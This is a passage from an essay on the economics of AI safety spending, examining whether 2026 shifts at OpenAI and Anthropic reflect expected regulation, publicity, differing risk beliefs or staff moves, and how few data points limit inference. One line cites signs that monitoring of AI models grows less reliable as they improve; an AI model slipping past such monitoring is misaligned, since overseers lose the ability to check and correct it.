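Comparing periods is more relevant. OpenAI was moving resources away from long-term research in early 2026, and by August it was pausing training for safety. These could be a low and a high equilibrium at the same firm, but only if its incentives were much the same in both periods. The incidents had changed those incentives considerably.

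### Regulation, publicity and beliefs

Firms may also be preparing for regulation. A developer that expects the law to require audits can save money by starting early, and developers that expect the same law will start at about the same time. Some of Anthropic's measures resemble a trial of the law it wants. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait.

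A firm that already meets a standard can also gain from making it compulsory, because the cost then falls mainly on its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's second essay on similar grounds, arguing that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards partly to solve collective action problems. A firm could ask for such standards either to escape a coordination failure or to burden its competitors.

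Developers outside a law's reach could help researchers tell whether firms are responding to expected regulation or to each other. If a Chinese developer that did not sell in the United States increased its safety research after its American rivals did, American legislation would be an unlikely explanation. The developer might still be responding to the same dangers as its rivals, or to Chinese rules, so researchers would have to allow for both.

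Publicity explains the timing of the announcements better than the decisions behind them. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic presented its delay to investors as a risk in October and to the public as leadership in November, after the shares had started trading. It adds that new products still came out in September and November, and that outsiders cannot check the original or new pretraining date. But the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

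The argument about motives predates the listing. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, arguing that Clark and Amodei believed what they said. Sincerity matters less here than it may seem, because a company that does safety research only to impress the public still does the research, and the return on that research could still depend on what its rivals do.

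Differing beliefs about risk may best explain the gaps in safety spending between firms. Suppose two developers would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and a research programme that costs 20 would halve the risk. A developer that puts the risk at 10% expects to save 50 and runs the programme, while one that puts it at 1% expects to save 5 and doesn't run it. They make different choices regardless of what each expects the other to do.

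People who worry about AI also tend to work at the same companies. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman as saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI disbanded its team on readiness for advanced AI in 2024, and that the majority of its most safety-conscious employees left while its staff grew from about 770 to 1,700. Such moves can widen the gap in safety research between two firms without changing the industry's total, since a researcher who leaves one developer often joins another.

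Several firms can also change their beliefs at once. Pachocki's September essay refers to the Hugging Face break-in and to signs that monitoring is becoming less reliable as models improve. Other developers may see similar signs in their own models, which would be another common shock.

### Too few firms and too few months

If five developers all published comparable monthly figures from July to November 2026, they would provide 25 observations, half as many as in the earlier example of five firms over ten years. The standard error would rise from about 0.40 to 0.57, too large to distinguish even a response of 0.76 from zero. The true standard error would probably be larger, because a firm's budget changes little from one month to the next.

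A longer record would not be enough if firms changed their definitions along the way. The most useful disclosure would report computing and staff at regular intervals, list safety research separately from monitoring and security, and include the totals from before any transfer. Evaluators inside the companies could check these numbers without publishing trade secrets. They could also confirm when Anthropic begins pretraining and whether the people it moved are still working on safety a year later.
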